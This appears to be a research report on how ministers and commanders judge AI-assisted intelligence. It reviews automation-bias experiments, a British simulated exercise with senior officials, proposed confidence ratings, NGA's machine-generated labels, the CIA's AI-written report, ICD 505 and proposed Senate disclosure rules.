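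Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, examined whether AI literacy helps people judge their own work with AI. They had 246 Americans solve 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test using ChatGPT. Participants had to send ChatGPT at least one message per problem, with no upper limit. At the end, they estimated how many problems they had got right and filled in the SNAIL questionnaire on AI literacy.

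On average, participants got 13.0 problems right and thought they had got 16.5. An earlier group of 3,543 people had averaged 9.5 on the same problems without AI, while ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7. The tool helped, but the typical participant added nothing to it. The researchers classified 59% of participants as relying heavily on ChatGPT, meaning that they copied in the problem and accepted the answer without questioning it. Participants averaged 82% confidence when they were right and 77% when they were wrong, and their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.62.

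People who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly tended to overestimate their scores by more, but the correlation was only 0.21, which accounts for about 4% of the variation in overestimation. The questionnaire's scales for critical appraisal and practical use had no significant link with overestimation, and none of the three scales predicted how well people's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The SNAIL is also a self-rating, so the correlation may only show that people who think highly of their technical knowledge also think highly of their test results. The paper's summary links higher AI literacy to less accurate self-assessment, which sounds like a warning against teaching people about AI, but these results are weak support for such a warning.

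It's also unclear whether using AI causes the overestimation. In a second study, Fernandes and colleagues promised a bonus for accurate estimates and included a group that worked without AI.

| Group | Average score (of 20) | Average estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT (245 people) | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Without AI (207 people) | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

AI raised both people's scores and their estimates of those scores, and both groups overestimated by almost the same amount. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) also found that AI had little effect on how accurately people judged their own results. In its trial of 704 people, participants slightly underestimated their results on a final test whether or not they had used an AI assistant, and the difference between the groups was small enough to be chance.

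These results are a reason not to use self-ratings to decide whether officials are ready for AI-assisted intelligence. An official who says "I understand how these systems work" may be right, but the statement is a poor predictor of whether they will catch a mistake.

### Whether explanations help

An explanation can help a reader by exposing a flaw in the AI's reasoning or by showing that the conclusion follows from facts the reader can check. But it can also make a wrong answer more persuasive, as the length experiment showed. The test of an explanation is whether readers accept more right answers without also accepting more wrong ones.

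Hood (2023), in *The Devil You Don't Know*, tested this with experienced professionals, who were more accurate when the AI's recommendations came with more explanation. Hood worked at NGA and ran the experiments on a fellowship at National Intelligence University. The professionals reported relying on the AI more, but their decisions showed that they did not. If they took about as much of its advice and did better, they probably became better at telling good advice from bad, without trusting the AI more. A survey alone would have recorded an increase in trust and missed this improvement.

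When the professionals could choose how much explanation to see, they were also more accurate, whatever level they chose, and disliked the AI less. Agencies could apply this by giving a minister a one-line summary with the supporting evidence a click away, although the finding comes from analysts and may not hold for a minister with five minutes to read. In a separate set of experiments, people who did not consider themselves experts accepted more of the AI's recommendations when the format changed each time. Hood therefore recommends standardising how such systems present their advice.

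The kind of explanation also matters. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs made people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust, especially among people with little AI background. Dreslin and Baweja describe an experiment in which an AI assistant marked cases where experts would probably disagree and gave arguments for the conflicting answers. The experts then reviewed more of these cases, and the relevance of the arguments affected how accurately they corrected the AI.

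An intelligence product could present the best case against its own judgement. A minister who reads "The brigade will probably cross the border, but the fuel deliveries would also fit an exercise" can ask about the fuel deliveries. Three more paragraphs on why the brigade will cross would mostly make the judgement look better supported.

### Saying that AI made it

Agencies that disclose the use of AI presumably hope that readers will check the product more carefully. The aircraft experiments partly test this, because the advice was identical except that it was attributed to either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst".

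Labeling the adviser as an AI or a human made little difference. The 702 younger members of the public switched in 12.1% of rounds with AI advice and 11.1% with human advice. The cadets switched in 6.5% and 6.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant. In the full nine-country sample, the effect depended on how much testing the adviser was said to have undergone. People switched most often for an extensively tested human, but when the adviser was still being tested, they switched more often for an AI. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may expect even an unfinished algorithm to do better than a partly trained person.

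Another experiment suggests that a label could make readers less cautious. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, a study of how accurately models state their confidence, cites Colombatto and Fleming's finding that people thought an AI system was more confident than a human who gave the same answer. If this applies to intelligence, a reader might take "likely" as a firmer statement from a machine than from an analyst. But people can think a source is confident without believing it, and nobody in these experiments read a labelled intelligence assessment.

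The cadets' behaviour suggests that a label describing testing may affect readers more than one that only mentions AI, but not all readers will respond in the same way. Dreslin and Baweja cite interviews with 12 expert decision-makers indicating that certificates for AI systems raise novices' trust but may lower that of experts, who can see them as marketing. They also cite a 2020 study in which people lost less trust after an AI error if the system had displayed its uncertainty beforehand. Agencies therefore have a practical reason to admit doubt early, since a minister who discovers an error without having been warned of the uncertainty may stop reading good products as well as bad ones.

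### Too much trust or too little

Trusting an automated system too much or too little can get people killed. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot missile systems mistook friendly aircraft for enemy targets, killing three people. The causes included failures in the automated identification and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes as a case of too little trust. In their account, the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the Aegis combat system's correct identification of the airliner that the ship shot down.

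As with alert thresholds, how trusting a reader should be depends on the relative cost of the two errors. If accepting a wrong judgement costs A and rejecting a right one costs R, the reader should accept a judgement when its probability of being right is above:

A ÷ (A + R)

If a commander thinks that striking on a wrong identification is nine times as bad as missing a real launcher, the threshold for striking is 90%.

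Counting a wrong acceptance as nine times as bad as a wrong rejection changes which reader does best on the 100 judgements in the worked case. The discerning reader wrongly accepts 5 and wrongly rejects 8, for a total penalty of 53 (5 × 9 + 8). The wary reader wrongly accepts 1 and wrongly rejects 32, for a penalty of 41. Accepting everything gives a penalty of 180. Better discrimination is useful both to someone reading a weather report and to someone approving a strike, but wariness helps only the second and is a fault in the first.

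The aircraft experiments cannot show which error is more common in government. Their advice was wrong about half the time, and an agency would not keep using a system that bad for simple yes-or-no identifications. Good systems may produce more automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If a minister reads ten AI-written items a week and 1% are wrong, the minister will receive an error about once every ten weeks. The minister will get little practice at spotting errors, and most checks will find nothing wrong.

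Decision-makers still need to be able to spot errors as AI improves, because a more accurate system makes fewer errors but each one is more likely to go unnoticed. For a highly accurate system, random checks by people who don't decide policy are probably a better safeguard than asking ministers to stay suspicious.

### How close the tasks come to reading intelligence

The experiments resemble different jobs in an intelligence system, and the main difference is what people could use to check the AI.

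| Experiment | Participants | Means of checking the AI | Closest intelligence role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | Adults in nine countries | The picture itself, at least in easier rounds | Operator identifying a target |
| Kahn and colleagues | Army cadets | The same | The same |
| Fernandes and colleagues | American adults | Their own reasoning and further questions to ChatGPT | Analyst working with a chatbot |
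| Steyvers and colleagues | American adults | The model's explanation and what they happened to know | Official reading a machine-generated answer |

The aircraft task is a poor guide to how a minister reads a paper on a foreign government's plans, because it took seconds, had a definite answer and let participants see the same evidence as their adviser. It is closer to the position of a commander who receives the airfield alert along with the image. A commander who receives only the coordinates and a score is closer to the participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, who had little to go on besides the AI's output.

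As in the experiments on probability words, participants could not question a briefer or compare earlier reports. Ministers can do both, so they should be better at telling good advice from bad than these results suggest, unless they are rushed or already favour a particular policy.

None of the four experiments tested an AI-assisted product, where the minister has to judge how well the analyst judged the AI. There is also little evidence about how analysts make that judgment. Dreslin and Baweja wrote in July 2025 that it remained unclear how analysts engage with the uncertainty that AI models report, and they had not yet begun the interview study they had designed to find out.

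A more realistic test would give officials 20 short assessments, four of them containing a serious AI error, and let them question a briefer before deciding which to act on. Each official's false-alarm rate, the share of flawed assessments they acted on, could only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, which is too coarse to grade individuals. The test would therefore have to compare groups, such as officials who had received error rates and those who had not.

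## Interviews and a simulated exercise with senior officials

In January 2024, 16 senior officials from across the British government took part in an exercise about the security of an election. They made decisions using intelligence assessments that drew partly on an AI system. The researchers had invented the system and its output. Most experiments on AI advice have used cadets or members of the public rather than senior officials.

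Hughes and colleagues ran the exercise at the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the Alan Turing Institute, for the Joint Intelligence Organisation (JIO) and GCHQ. They wanted to know when analysts should tell decision-makers about AI, how to explain its limits, and what decision-makers need to learn. Between June 2023 and January 2024 they also held interviews and focus groups with 30 intelligence analysts, assessment staff and other officials. Most of the evidence about decision-makers comes from the exercise, because the interviews were mainly with people who produce intelligence.

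### How the officials reacted

The AI system in the scenario was a classifier that engineers could plausibly build. The officials examined its findings much more closely than decision-makers usually examine other intelligence. A minority asked for technical details, such as where the system had been used before, how it had performed in evaluations and how its developers had trained it. All the officials were uncomfortable with output from a model that nobody could interpret. They wanted corroboration they could understand, whether from open sources or secret intelligence. They would let an AI finding start an investigation or guide the search for more information, but would not take high-stakes action on it alone.

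The officials were right to ask for corroboration, and to ask for it from sources other than AI, because two findings from one model may be only slightly better evidence than one. But officials may struggle to tell which sources are free of AI. For example, an intercepted message in plain English looks like an ordinary source even if software translated it.

The officials also trusted AI more to identify events than to work out what caused them. This is broadly right for a classifier, which can learn to recognise a faked video from labelled examples, but those examples contain nothing about who ordered the fake or why. However, when events are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct alerts, so officials still need to ask how often the alerts are right. The distinction is also harder to apply to language models, which write explanations of causes as fluently as they report events. A reader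 of an AI-assisted paper may not know whether a causal explanation came from the analyst or the model.

The officials' knowledge of AI varied widely. Those with technical expertise led the discussion, and the others could not join in for parts of it. One participant, who admitted to knowing very little about AI, said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision." Another would not make a policy decision "without prior expert discussion and assurance about the model". In a real meeting, the person who best understands the classifier could gain influence at the expense of the expert on the foreign government.

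The officials considered it essential to have a technical expert in the room. That expert would need to volunteer information as well as answer questions, because the people who know least about AI are the least likely to know what to ask.

### How much one exercise can show

Hughes and colleagues describe the officials' reactions with words such as "a minority" and "several", not counts. With only 16 officials, counts would not have added much. If 4 of 16 randomly chosen officials had asked for technical details, the true share among all senior officials could be from about 7% to 52%. The 16 were also not a random sample, and they talked to each other, so their views were not independent.

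The exercise shows how wary the officials were, but it did not measure whether they could tell sound AI findings from faulty ones.

Hughes and colleagues also acknowledge that knowing researchers were watching may have changed the officials' behaviour. People in an exercise about AI have good reason to ask searching questions about it, but they might ask fewer late at night in a real crisis, when they have many other things to think about.

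The study used only one scenario, which involved a classifier, so the results may not carry over to an official who reads a text drafted by a language model. It also left out operational and tactical decisions, such as those of a commander who has minutes to act on an airfield alert. The participants were senior officials, and Hughes and colleagues do not report any ministers among them.

The fieldwork is now almost three years old. Hughes and colleagues expected officials to demand less assurance as AI became part of daily life, and many officials have probably used chatbots regularly since then. Officials' wariness in January 2024 is therefore weak evidence that they are equally wary today.

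### Reducing many measurements to one rating

An AI system comes with more information than a minister can read before a meeting, including error rates, precision and recall at different thresholds, and the origins of the model and its training data. Hughes and colleagues propose that analysts reduce this to two measures, the model's accuracy and its historic consistency, and then combine them into a single "statistical confidence" rating. The rating would help analysts choose a term from the probability yardstick and write the statement on analytic confidence. Analysts already treat doubts about human sources in much the same way.

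An alert for a rare event shows what a single rating can leave out. Suppose a classifier looks for videos that a foreign state has faked to influence an election. In every test, it has found 90% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 1% of the other videos. Election officials use it first on every video about the election, then on a small group from accounts they already suspect.

| | All election videos | Videos from suspect accounts |
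|---|---|---|
| Videos examined | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Foreign fakes among them | 100 | 500 |
| Fakes found | 90 | 450 |
| False alarms | about 1,000 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 99% | 94.5% |
| Share of alerts that are right | 8% | 99% |

The classifier is perfectly consistent and 99% accurate on the full set of videos, so it would get a high rating there, even though only about one in 12 of its alerts is right. On the suspect accounts, almost every alert is right, but a rating based on accuracy would be lower because the classifier is less accurate there.

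Accuracy also counts missed fakes and false alarms equally. Suppose two better classifiers each make 60 mistakes on the 100,000 videos, making both 99.94% accurate. One misses 50 of the 100 fakes and raises 10 false alarms, while the other misses 10 and raises 50. A minister about to publicly accuse a foreign government should prefer the first, because 83% of its alerts are right, compared with 64% for the second. An election official who wants to find as many fakes as possible should prefer the second.

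Combining accuracy with consistency causes a further problem, because analysts need accuracy to choose a term from the yardstick and consistency to set the confidence rating. Suppose one model has been right 60% of the time in every year of its use, while another has averaged 80% but ranged from 60% to 100%. If an analyst had nothing else to go on, the first record would support "likely" with fairly high confidence, and the second "highly likely" with low confidence. Yet both models might receive a combined rating of "moderate", and someone who saw only that rating could not tell them apart.

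Under the proposal, analysts would still see the underlying measurements and be responsible for taking them into account, which is a safeguard. Most of the problem would disappear if they rated how reliable the alert was under the conditions in which the system raised it, rather than how reliable the model was. For example, they could write "About one in 12 alerts like this has proved right," which is much harder to misread than "high statistical confidence."

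The rating's name, "statistical confidence", could itself confuse people, because it would add another meaning to a word that already has too many. According to a research paper from the National Intelligence University, an American government institution, existing confidence levels confuse both analysts and their readers, partly because agencies define them differently. Critics also object that these levels give a false sense of precision and misuse a tool that suits only statistics.

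### What Norwegian commanders wanted

Senior Norwegian officers had similar trouble with confidence ratings in a 2019 study that did not concern AI. For *Uncertainty handling in estimative intelligence*, Isaksen and McNaught interviewed ten users of military intelligence, most of them ranked brigadier or above, and eight intelligence analysts.

Most of the officers preferred likelihoods in words, though the interviews did not establish how far they connected those words with the official ranges. This preference is not strong evidence against printing numbers, since people can like a format they misread. The officers also struggled to see how analysts arrived at their confidence ratings. One complained of "a lack of a disciplined approach" to working out and communicating them. Several thought that analysts gave them plenty of facts but were reluctant to make predictions.

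Officers and analysts all agreed that a decision-maker needs to know whether further collection and analysis could reduce the doubt enough to change the decision. A rating of a model's past performance doesn't contain that information. In the election example, an alert that is probably false may still be worth an hour of a video specialist's time, because that could settle the question. If the only way to settle it is to recruit an agent in a foreign ministry, the minister will have to decide without an answer.

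When time allowed, most of the officers also wanted to see several possible scenarios, each with a likelihood and confidence level. Military planners usually present the enemy's most likely course of action and the most dangerous one. One officer said these two were often not enough during planning, and that commanders had a "moral obligation" to consider multiple explanations. Another said high-risk decisions required more insight and understanding.

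Both the Norwegian officers and the British officials wanted more than a single rating for serious decisions. The British officials asked for corroboration and an expert, while the Norwegians wanted alternatives and, if there was time, a look at the analysis behind the judgement. Isaksen and McNaught chose the officers and sent them the questions in advance, so the interviews record considered preferences rather than behaviour under pressure. The officers said that what they wanted would depend on the time available.

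### Who should carry the uncertainty

One interviewee told Hughes and colleagues that a report has gone wrong if it needs "any skill and interpretation on the part of a reader". On this view, analysts should examine the AI, allow for its weaknesses and give the minister a judgement in the usual terms. Yet participants repeatedly suggested that decision-makers need a baseline understanding of AI before they base an important decision on it. The same person could have made both points, since Hughes and colleagues cite interviews on 11 August 2023 both for the remark about skill and for the need for readers to understand uncertainty from AI.

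There are good practical reasons to leave the work to analysts. They are trained to weigh evidence, while ministers have little time and may change jobs before they have learned much about AI. One interviewee also warned that decision-makers who hear a lot about a tool may give its output too much weight and disregard other sources. The Analysis Function's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Hub*, which is civil service guidance for government analysts in general, likewise makes analysts responsible for understanding the limits of AI tools and validating their output before it shapes advice to ministers.

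Hughes and colleagues cite the Covid-19 pandemic as a reason to educate decision-makers. The public inquiry heard that Boris Johnson, then Prime Minister, had struggled to understand key terms, statistics and graphs, even with scientific advisers to explain them. Britain's chief scientific adviser said that his European counterparts had complained of similar problems with their own leaders. But the example may show that leaders need to know more about statistics, or that their advisers needed a clearer way to present them.

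A stronger argument for educating readers is that specialists can have interests of their own. *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026), an essay on training for analysts, argues that people who use AI output need to understand it themselves and not rely on those who build or run the tools. Some specialists benefit when their tools look impressive, and many have narrow technical training that taught them little about judging what an output means. The essay recommends that analysts ask what kinds of question a tool can address, whether its training data resemble the case at hand, and whether the output is a description, a prediction, a classification or a claim about causes. The argument also applies to ministers, because an agency that has spent heavily on a system has a reason to speak well of it to them.

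Analysts and decision-makers can settle much of this dispute by dividing the work. Analysts should calculate how often an alert is right, check the tool against other evidence and find out whether apparently separate reports share a source. A minister has neither the time nor the data to do this, but has to decide how much certainty an action requires, because that depends on the consequences of being wrong. An 8% chance that a video is a foreign fake may justify asking a website to preserve its records, but not expelling an ambassador. The analyst may not know which action the minister is considering.

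To make that decision, a minister needs to know that most alerts can be wrong even when a system is very accurate, and that an analyst can tell them what share is wrong. This is far less than a machine learning course would teach, but more than the interviewee's ideal report would require them to know. Readers of a machine-generated product need to know more, because no analyst is there to deal with the uncertainty for them.

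As a compromise, Hughes and colleagues propose keeping the main text readable for anyone and providing technical detail on request, perhaps in an annex. This would spare most readers a page of metrics. But it would mainly help the people who already led the discussion in the exercise, because the participant who knew too little about AI to decide would probably not have asked for the annex. The one or two figures a decision depends on should therefore be in the main text.

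### Training to build trust

Hughes and colleagues made six recommendations:

1. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who sets British standards for analysts, should issue guidance on how to describe uncertainty that comes from AI and when to tell readers that AI contributed.
2. Assessments should present technical information in layers.
3. The UK Intelligence Assessment Academy should find out what training analysts need and help develop it.
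4. Decision-makers and their staff should receive training in the basics of AI and in how agencies check it.
5. Experts should offer short, optional briefings just before high-stakes meetings that rely on AI.
6. The government should set up a formal accreditation programme for AI systems used in intelligence analysis.

The stated purpose of the fourth recommendation is to build decision-makers' trust in assessments informed by AI, which is different from teaching them when to withhold trust. A briefing that led officials to accept every AI finding would build trust but make them worse at their jobs. Hughes and colleagues do say elsewhere that decision-makers need to factor uncertainty from AI into their decisions, and a course that taught this would have to include examples of AI getting things wrong.

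There is still a case for building trust. The officials in the exercise were wary, and wariness has drawbacks when a system is good. One interviewee warned that failing to use AI on growing volumes of data could lead to an intelligence failure. An official who insists on a second source for every AI warning may get that source too late. But the right level of trust depends on the system, so a general course can't set it in advance.

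Hughes and colleagues also expect that expert briefings may become unnecessary as decision-makers grow more comfortable with AI. But comfort is a poor reason to stop them, because in experiments on automation bias, people with a little experience of AI relied on its advice more than people with none did. It would be better to stop the briefings once officials can reliably reject faulty findings without them.

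### Exercises and surveys in 2026

More recent research has involved officials from other countries, though not as readers of intelligence products. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. The officials played cabinet members in a crisis in which criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. In the second round, a rival company released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download.

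The officials had no trustworthy way to assess the first model's risks themselves, so they had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them. They concluded that governments need independent experts who can test AI. The British officials had also wanted expert assurance about a model, but they had an expert in the room to ask. An intelligence agency that buys a commercial model could easily end up in the first group's position, with the supplier's own test results as its main evidence.

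For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 American national security practitioners, who agreed that the government lacks independent capacity to test AI systems. A majority put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. In the foreword, Jack Shanahan, a retired air force general, and Philip Reiner warn that people who misjudge AI may rely on it too much in some areas and underestimate it in others.

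The survey was designed to record what practitioners believe about AI, not to test what they know. Someone who fears that AI will escape human control can still accept a false alert from an image classifier, because judging each risk requires different knowledge. A high level of concern therefore doesn't show how well officials would handle an AI-assisted product.

There is even less evidence about the most senior readers. In November 2026 the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that his AI minister had raised "everyone's understanding of the issues" far above where it had been a few months earlier, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*. The remark suggests that ministers had a lot to learn as recently as mid-2026, but Burnham was praising a colleague and cited no measurement. He was also talking about AI in general,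 so the remark has no direct bearing on how ministers read intelligence.

### Whether Britain has issued the guidance

The British government has not published the guidance on AI that Hughes and colleagues asked for. When their study came out in April 2024, the Deputy Prime Minister, Oliver Dowden, promised only to "carefully consider" its findings. The government's announcement, *AI will be key to future national security decision making*, cited an existing framework on generative AI for government staff in general. It also described training for ministers and officials as a way to build trust in the technology.

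Eleven months later, the UK government published two documents where such guidance would naturally have appeared. One explains the probability yardstick and confidence ratings, and the other, PHIA (2025), sets out the common standards for intelligence analysis. Neither mentions AI. An archived copy of the yardstick web page from June 2026 shows no update.

PHIA may have given analysts guidance that it has not made public. Its team belongs to the Joint Intelligence Organisation (JIO), which lists the impact of emerging technologies among its projects but gives no further detail. The *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) of Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee records no AI guidance or training for readers in its entries on the JIO, but those entries stop in March 2024, a month before the study appeared. They do show that the JIO was already developing INDEX, a platform that uses machine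 learning to help analysts find relevant material. They also show that it had only 116 staff in March 2024 and produced 235 assessments and briefs in the preceding year. During 2022/23 it had moved two people from work on professional standards and tradecraft to its assessment teams, so a staff shortage could be one reason for the lack of published guidance.

An accreditation programme would also need people who can test AI systems. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Knack, Shute and Ashurst, 2026) found that supply and demand for testing services were both still limited. Hughes and colleagues propose that accreditation set minimum requirements and that each organisation then approve a system for a specific problem. This approval matters most to a decision-maker, because a classifier whose alerts are almost always right when it searches suspect accounts may raise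 mostly false alarms when it searches every video.

The published standards currently leave much of the decision about disclosing AI use to the analyst. PHIA tells analysts to record any methods they use and says that they "may make reference to them in the product". It also tells them to identify the sources that matter most to their judgements and, where appropriate, to describe weaknesses in the evidence. A careful analyst might well mention AI when doing so, but the standards don't explicitly require it.

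## What agencies tell readers about machine-made products

British analysts can largely decide for themselves whether to mention AI in a paper. American agencies have published more about what they tell readers, and one labels the products its software makes.

### NGA's label

In June 2025 Whitworth, then NGA's director, announced that the agency had begun putting a standard template around every AI-generated product. According to Breaking Defense, the template contains the words "machine-generated GEOINT". Whitworth suggested that NGA was the first of the 18 American intelligence agencies to routinely label such products. He wanted combatant commanders, the defence secretary and the president to know that no person had worked on the product, so that they could assess it, ask further questions and understand the risk.

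A mark that shows which parts of a product a machine made is called a provenance label. NGA's label includes a matrix that covers two steps separately. One is exploitation, which means examining an image and identifying what is in it. The other is dissemination, which means sending the result to readers. Software fills in the matrix automatically, and there are four possible combinations:

| Who examined the image | Who sent the product | What a reader can infer |
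|---|---|---|
| Software | Software | Nobody looked at the image before the product arrived |
| Software | A person | Somebody released the product but may not have checked the image |
| A person | Software | An analyst identified the objects and software passed on the result |
| A person | A person | This is an ordinary product and presumably has no label |

A commander who receives an alert about six bombers should treat these cases differently, because in the third row an analyst saw the bombers and can answer questions. The second row is the hardest to interpret, since the person who released the product may have studied the image for an hour or simply clicked a button. It is unclear how often NGA uses the middle rows. Whitworth described the labelled products as "100 percent machine-generated", but the matrix would have little purpose if that were true of all of them.

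NGA would not release a picture of the template or the full text of its disclosures, so outsiders can't tell whether the label names the model, gives an error rate or shows whether NGA has accredited the model.

### The CIA's AI-written report

On April 9, 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the agency had produced its first AI-generated intelligence report, which Defense One dates to 2025. Press accounts differ on how much the AI did. Defense One writes only that the CIA used AI to generate the report, Semafor describes it as written without human involvement, and The Decoder, citing Politico, calls it "fully autonomous". Defense One's description would still be accurate if a person had chosen the question, selected the source material and approved the text, but The Decoder's would not.

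None of these accounts gives the report's subject or readers, or says whether anyone labelled it or reviewed it before release, so it is hard to judge how big a step the report was. An assessment of a nuclear programme for the president would be a much bigger step than a summary of foreign press coverage for a few CIA staff. Semafor suggests that the report may be the first written with no human involvement. NGA was already circulating machine-generated products ten months before Ellis spoke, although those were probably more annotated images and locations than prose.

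The CIA's planned AI "coworkers" may affect more readers than that one report. Ellis expects them to be part of all the agency's analytic software within two years, helping to draft key judgements, edit text and compare drafts with tradecraft standards. Key judgements are the short conclusions at the front of an assessment, and a busy minister may read nothing else. AI would therefore help write the most important part of papers that count as AI-assisted rather than machine-generated.

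Checking a draft against tradecraft standards also has limits. Software can confirm that a draft uses an approved probability term, describes its sources and mentions an alternative explanation. The sentence "It is likely that the brigade will cross the border, though it may be on exercise" could pass the probability and alternative checks even if a translation program had mistranslated the intercept behind it. A model that checks its own draft may repeat its mistake. Passing the check shows that a draft has the right form, but a reader who hears about the check could easily take it as evidence that the judgement is sound.

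The CIA has since signalled that it intends to adopt AI quickly. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*, quotes the agency's director, John Ratcliffe, as saying there is no "risk-free approach to emerging tech". That is true, but people who act on the CIA's reports share the risk, and they can't allow for it unless they know which reports AI helped to write.

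### Citing AI as a source

The most detailed American rules on disclosing AI concern open-source intelligence, which comes from public or commercial material. The current sourcing standard, ICS 206-01, is dated December 2, 2024, according to *Intelligence Community Directives*, the Federation of American Scientists' list of published rules. Federal News Network reports that it replaced a 2017 version that was not public.

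The 2017 version of the US intelligence community's citation standard did not mention AI, but the new one treats AI tools as sources, according to Pangea Research's guide for investigators. Analysts must cite a tool in enough detail for a reader to judge what it contributed and how far to trust it. The guide says the results of software that identifies objects in imagery depend on the training data, the accuracy rate and the confidence threshold the analyst chose. The checklist in Zubic's *ICS 206–01* includes the tool's name and version, the origin of its training data, and performance measures such as precision and recall. *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*, by GovCIO Media & Research, quotes Chris Rasmussen, an adviser at ODNI, as saying that the guidance lets analysts cite AI's judgements or scores and "how they were determined".

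A reader who received all this would know much more than NGA's label is known to provide, but in practice the citation may not include all of it. *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, Mason's blog post for a company that sells open-source tools, reproduces one of the standard's sample descriptions of a generative AI source. The sample gives the platform's name and the full prompt, which asks for a formal report on Beijing with citations from National Geographic. It does not mention how often the platform invents facts. The prompt shows that the analyst asked for citations, but not whether they are real.

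How much agencies tell readers also depends on the kind of product. According to Pangea Research, a full assessment must describe the quality of each source, while a curated product such as a daily media summary only has to identify its sources. Summarising the news is an obvious use for a language model, so readers may get the least information about some of the products that rely most on AI.

The standard does help people who later investigate mistakes. If a source changes rapidly and helped shape a product's conclusions, the agency must keep a record of it for at least a year. An AI answer should count as rapidly changing, since the same question may get a different answer the next day.

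The standard applies to all-source papers as well as purely open-source ones, but it covers only the public and commercial material in them. An analyst who uses a language model to summarise foreign newspapers has to cite the model, but this standard does not clearly require the same for a summary of intercepted phone calls, even though the minister cannot look up the calls.

### The duty to inform recipients

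A broader rule, ICD 505, also covers secret material. Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, signed it on January 17, 2025. The directive, published as ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), requires agencies to tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when the data they receive was "produced or substantially influenced" by the agencies' AI. This should cover many AI-assisted products as well as machine-generated ones.

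The directive does not define "substantially influenced". If software translated one of the 30 messages behind a paper, an analyst could reasonably decide that the influence was minor, even if the main judgement depended on that message. Agencies may also withhold the notice for operational reasons, for security, or to protect sources and methods, and they do not have to tell the reader that they have done so. The rule exempts free public AI tools that agencies use unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else. An analyst who asked a free chatbot for background on a foreign general would not have to disclose it under this directive.

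If the CIA finished its 2025 AI-written report after ICD 505 took effect, and no exception applied, the directive on its face required the agency to tell readers that AI had written the report. Public accounts do not show whether it did.

The directive also requires a chief AI officer for the intelligence agencies as a whole and one in each agency. Each agency's officer oversees its AI systems from adoption to removal and sets up a process for deciding who is accountable for inaccurate outputs and how to respond to them. Agencies must enter each model in a central registry, audit their systems periodically, keep testing for unexpected changes in performance, and tell users how to report poor performance. An agency can waive some minimum safeguards but must report each waiver within three days.

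If agencies follow these rules, they should hold much of the information a decision-maker needs, such as when someone last tested a model and what problems users have reported. But the directive opens the registry to the intelligence agencies, not to the people they serve, and its requirements for AI skills apply only to intelligence staff. A defence secretary who notices a watermark would have to ask someone inside an agency to look up this information.

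The Trump administration amended the directive in 2025 to reflect new executive orders but kept the duty to inform recipients. The directive's future is less certain, because ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, an archived list that includes it, has a notice that all such policies are under review.

### Proposals in the Senate

The U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill, would add stricter rules for intelligence that could inform lethal targeting. Several of its sections affect who learns about AI's role:

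| Section | What it would require | Who would get the information |
|---|---|---|
| 702 | A review of AI in lethal targeting, including whether people must check its output before release and how users learn its limits | Congressional intelligence committees |
| 703 | A study of whether agencies should identify intelligence that AI generated or materially changed | AI officers in the agencies |
| 705 | Reports every 180 days on planned new uses of AI, including tests already done and still needed | Congressional intelligence committees, in classified form |
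| 706 | Labels on AI output used to produce intelligence for lethal targeting | Anyone who later handles the data on an intelligence system |

Section 706 is the most useful to a commander. Its label would have to state that AI was used, name the system or model, describe its task and give a contact who can answer questions about its data and performance. If two reports of a missile launcher came from the same model, the commander could see this on the labels and not count them as independent evidence.

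The bill would also require the label to stay prominent as the data moved between users, but only on "a system of the intelligence community". NGA already feeds its detections into other military systems, where a commander may well read an alert, and the bill doesn't clearly require the label to appear there. The bill also doesn't require the label to include an error rate.

Section 703 orders a study of whether to do roughly what ICD 505 already requires, probably because the bill also addresses how to preserve the information "throughout the intelligence lifecycle". A watermark on a finished report disappears when an analyst copies a paragraph into another paper, so later readers may not know that AI wrote the paragraph.

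The same section would set up a system for tracking incidents, but only those that compromise an AI system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. These are security terms, so the tracking system would cover a hacked classifier but probably not one that mistook fuel trucks for launchers. It would therefore not produce the error rates that labels lack.

The Senate Intelligence Committee sent the bill to the full Senate on May 20, 2026. Its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated August 5, recommends that the bill pass and notes that another section would write ICD 203, the existing standards for analysts, into law. None of these provisions binds an agency unless Congress enacts it. Congress passed the 2025 intelligence act as part of a larger law, so the AI sections could change in negotiations over a wider package.

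### Separating the machine's work from the analyst's

In June 2026 a researcher at National Intelligence University proposed in the CIA's journal that agencies require analysts to separate AI's contributions from their own and to describe the prompts they used. The researcher also proposed audit logs and reviews of cases where AI-derived judgements led to mistakes.

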